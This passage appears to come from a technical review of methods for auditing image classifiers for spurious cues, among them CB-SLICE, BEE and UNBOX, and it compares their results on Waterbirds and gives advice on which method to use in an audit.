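
- (0.05, −0.05) for a waterbird on water
- (−0.95, 0.95) for a waterbird on land

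The unusual images stand out clearly, but the usual background almost disappears. A landbird on land has (−0.05, 0.05) by the same calculation, so most waterbirds on water would end up close to most landbirds on land. Calculating the averages from images with balanced backgrounds avoids this, because every image then keeps a difference of 0.5 in one direction or the other.

Alblas and colleagues tested the method on images of dog breeds and military vehicles. They added motion blur, snow, rain and black bars to some images, and the method identified such disturbances in the dog images. The vehicle images clustered by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. The researchers conclude that the method could speed up manual checks but isn't ready to replace them.

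Their class averages may also have been noisy, because they came from 762 images of 93 dog breeds, or about eight per breed. One unusual photograph could noticeably shift an average.

### Tracing errors to named concepts

A separate model's description of a slice may be unrelated to why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model as the classifier. This model predicts named concepts such as "webbed feet" and "hooked beak", then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the model misclassifies a duck as a landbird, the error usually starts with a wrongly predicted concept.

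Anyone can change a predicted concept by hand and see how the label responds. CB-SLICE uses this to find the concepts that matter most for the misclassified images. For concept i, with a predicted probability of c_i, the score is

T_i = (1 − c_i) × D(y if the concept is absent, y) + c_i × D(y if the concept is present, y)

Here y is the original set of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

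Suppose a model gives a duck a 30% chance of being a waterbird and a 20% chance of having webbed feet. Setting "webbed feet" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 20%, and setting it to present raises it to 90%. The two divergences are 0.026 and 0.794, so the score is 0.8 × 0.026 + 0.2 × 0.794, or about 0.18. If changing "long bill" moves the waterbird probability by only two percentage points either way, its score is about 0.001.

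The score weights each change by the model's own confidence, so the filter is less likely to select a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence. If the model were wrongly 99% sure that the duck had no webbed feet, its waterbird probability would start at about 20%, and the score would drop to about 0.01. Konforti and colleagues report that filtering the concepts improves the slices overall, so this weakness may not matter much in practice. An auditor could check by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones.

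After the filtering, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by their concept predictions. It explains each slice by changing one concept at a time and finding the changes that would most affect which slice an image belongs to.

CB-SLICE also ranks the slices, partly by the average cosine similarity between each image and the centre of its slice. AttributionScanner uses nearly the same measure for coherence. Very small slices score highly on this measure too easily. CB-SLICE reduces this problem by multiplying its ranking score by 1 − exp(−n/τ), where n is the effective size of the slice and τ is a setting. With τ at 10, a slice of two images keeps 18% of its score, and a slice of 30 keeps 95%.

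Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But it only works for concept bottleneck models, and someone has to supply or generate the list of concepts. If the list includes beaks and feet but not water, the explanation can't include the lake. An auditor with a finished ResNet-50 would have to train a concept bottleneck model, which might have different faults.

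### Finding a cue when no images contradict it

Methods that depend on errors can't find a fault that no validation image exposes. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method that looks for spurious cues in the classifier's weights instead. BEE trains a linear layer on embeddings from a model such as CLIP.

The weights for each class start as the embedding of the class name, so "waterbird" begins as CLIP's representation of that word. Training then moves the weights towards whatever helps to predict the label. Because the weights are in the same space as text, a program can compare them with words:

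1. Write captions for the training images and extract phrases from them.
2. Remove phrases that name or describe a class, using a language model and a dictionary of related words.
3. Score each remaining phrase by its similarity to the weights of one class, minus its lowest similarity to the weights of any class.
4. Sort the scores and keep the phrases above the point where the curve bends most sharply.

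If "bamboo" has a similarity of 0.30 to the landbird weights and 0.10 to the waterbird weights, its landbird score is the difference, 0.20. A phrase that is equally similar to both scores 0. On Waterbirds, BEE picked out forest, bamboo and grass for landbirds, and water, lake and boat for waterbirds.

The score uses the final weights, so it doesn't show how much of the association came from training. CLIP may already place "waterbird" close to "lake", in which case "lake" could score highly even if training hardly changed the weights. Comparing the scores before and after training would separate CLIP's contribution from that of training. Păduraru and colleagues say that telling these sources apart is still an open problem, although they believe most of the cues they found come from the dataset.

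BEE was tested without counterexamples by removing the images with unusual backgrounds from the Waterbirds training data, then retraining the linear layer with a penalty for being closer to a cue in one class than in another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. With random phrases in place of BEE's cues, it reached only 46.6%, so the choice of phrases mattered.

BEE also linked firemen with the "fire truck" class in a CLIP model trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The model correctly classified all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. When the pictures also contained firemen but no fire truck, it classified 5.3% of them as "peafowl" and 93.4% as "fire truck". An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of the pictures with firemen.

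The rise in "fire truck" answers is better evidence than the drop in accuracy, since any people in the picture could lower accuracy by drawing attention away from the bird. Testing the classifier on pictures of bakers and a peafowl would show how much of the drop comes from this distraction.

BEE needs a classifier whose weights share a space with text. An auditor with an ordinary ResNet-50 could run BEE on the same training data to find likely cues, but would then have to test whether the ResNet-50 uses them.

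Sometimes an auditor has neither the weights nor the training data. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, assume that the classifier returns only probabilities. Their system searches for a description of a picture that gives a chosen class a high probability:

1. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a short description, starting with "a picture of a bird" for Waterbirds.
2. The classifier returns the probability of the chosen class.
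3. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and with a target of 0.9, then turns both results into a written instruction. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 calls for more changes in the same direction.
4. One language model suggests changes, and another rewrites the description.

LLaVA lists five details in each picture that gets a high probability. The most frequent details become the suspected cues. For the Waterbirds dataset, these included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

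Some of these details may come from the image generator rather than the classifier. Generators often place birds on branches, regardless of which features affect the classifier's output. Generating the same number of bird images without feedback from the classifier would show how often branches appear by default.

Carnemolla and colleagues also found that the system has difficulty with textures and other cues that are hard to put into words. The system runs for up to 1,000 steps per class, at about 15 seconds per step on two high-end processors, so a class can take a little over four hours.

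### Which scores can be compared

UNBOX reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds, but this figure reflects both discovery and retraining. Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP and the discovered words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained a classifier on those groups with Group DRO. This step needed the full training set, although finding the cue needed no data. Retraining with the true groups gave 89.9%, so any method that found the word "water" might have scored about the same.

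The retraining method can make a bigger difference than the groups. The same comparison lists GEORGE at 76.2%, but in ExMap's experiments, deep feature reweighting with GEORGE's groups reached 91.7%.

Other scores come from tasks that are even less alike:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISLIX | Errors and a box around each object | Spurious cues that lead to correct answers | Five Waterbirds slices below 70% accuracy |
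| Domino | Images, labels and predictions | Cues that CLIP represents poorly | 90% of top-ranked Waterbirds images in the right group |
| FACTS | The same, and a classifier it can retrain | Cues that CLIP represents poorly | 100% on the same test |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model | Cues missing from the list of concepts | Better recovery of known biases than earlier methods |
| BEE | Training images, and embeddings shared with text | Cues that the captions don't mention | Worst-group accuracy up from 43.2% to 57.9%, without counterexamples |
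| UNBOX | Output probabilities | Cues that are hard to describe or draw | 88.6% worst-group accuracy after retraining |
| Subtracting the class average | Labeled test images and a CLIP-type model | The usual background of a class | Identified disturbances added to dog photographs |

BEE's 57.9% and UNBOX's 88.6% are both worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, but they aren't directly comparable because BEE's is for a linear layer trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds, while UNBOX's is for a classifier retrained on data that included them. In another test, adding BEE's cues to CLIP's prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 35.2% to 50.3% without any training on Waterbirds. In each case, the improvement over the same model without the cues is more informative than the final score.

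The 90% and 100% for Domino and FACTS are shares of images in a slice, so they can't be compared with these accuracies. VISLIX's result is a count of five slices, and a higher count isn't necessarily better, because splitting one fault into three slices would raise it.

### Choosing a method for an audit

An auditor who has the network and suspects that it relies on the wrong part of the picture should start with attribution-weighted embeddings. They also cover images that the classifier gets right, so they can reveal a shortcut before it causes any errors. BEE can do this too and names the cue in words, but it suits classifiers built on CLIP-type embeddings.

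Domino is a reasonable first choice when a classifier already makes too many mistakes and the user wants to know which images it fails on. FACTS is worth the extra training when one strong correlation seems likely. VISLIX is better suited to object detectors, where one photograph may contain a dozen objects and only one mistake. It is also useful for finding labels that are wrong for a whole species or product type. In either case, someone should look at the photographs before reading the generated explanation, because a plausible explanation can make a wrong label look like a fault in the model.

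For a system that has to work in snow, rain or poor light, subtracting the class average is a way to group test images by those conditions with little computation. CB-SLICE makes most sense when a team hasn't yet chosen its model and experts can agree on the concepts. Dermatologists, for example, already describe skin lesions by features such as asymmetry.

UNBOX is useful when a company offers only an online service and the auditor has no suitable images. An auditor who has suitable images can test the classifier more directly by swapping the backgrounds and sending both versions to the service. This takes two queries per image, while UNBOX takes up to 1,000 steps per class.

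With a trained network and a labeled validation set, it is worth clustering the images twice, once by attribution and once by appearance. A misclassified kingfisher might fall into a "water" slice in the first clustering and a "kingfisher" slice in the second. Pasting the kingfishers onto land would show which slice describes the problem. If the classifier then labels them correctly, it was using the water. If it still labels them as waterbirds, it needs more training on kingfishers.
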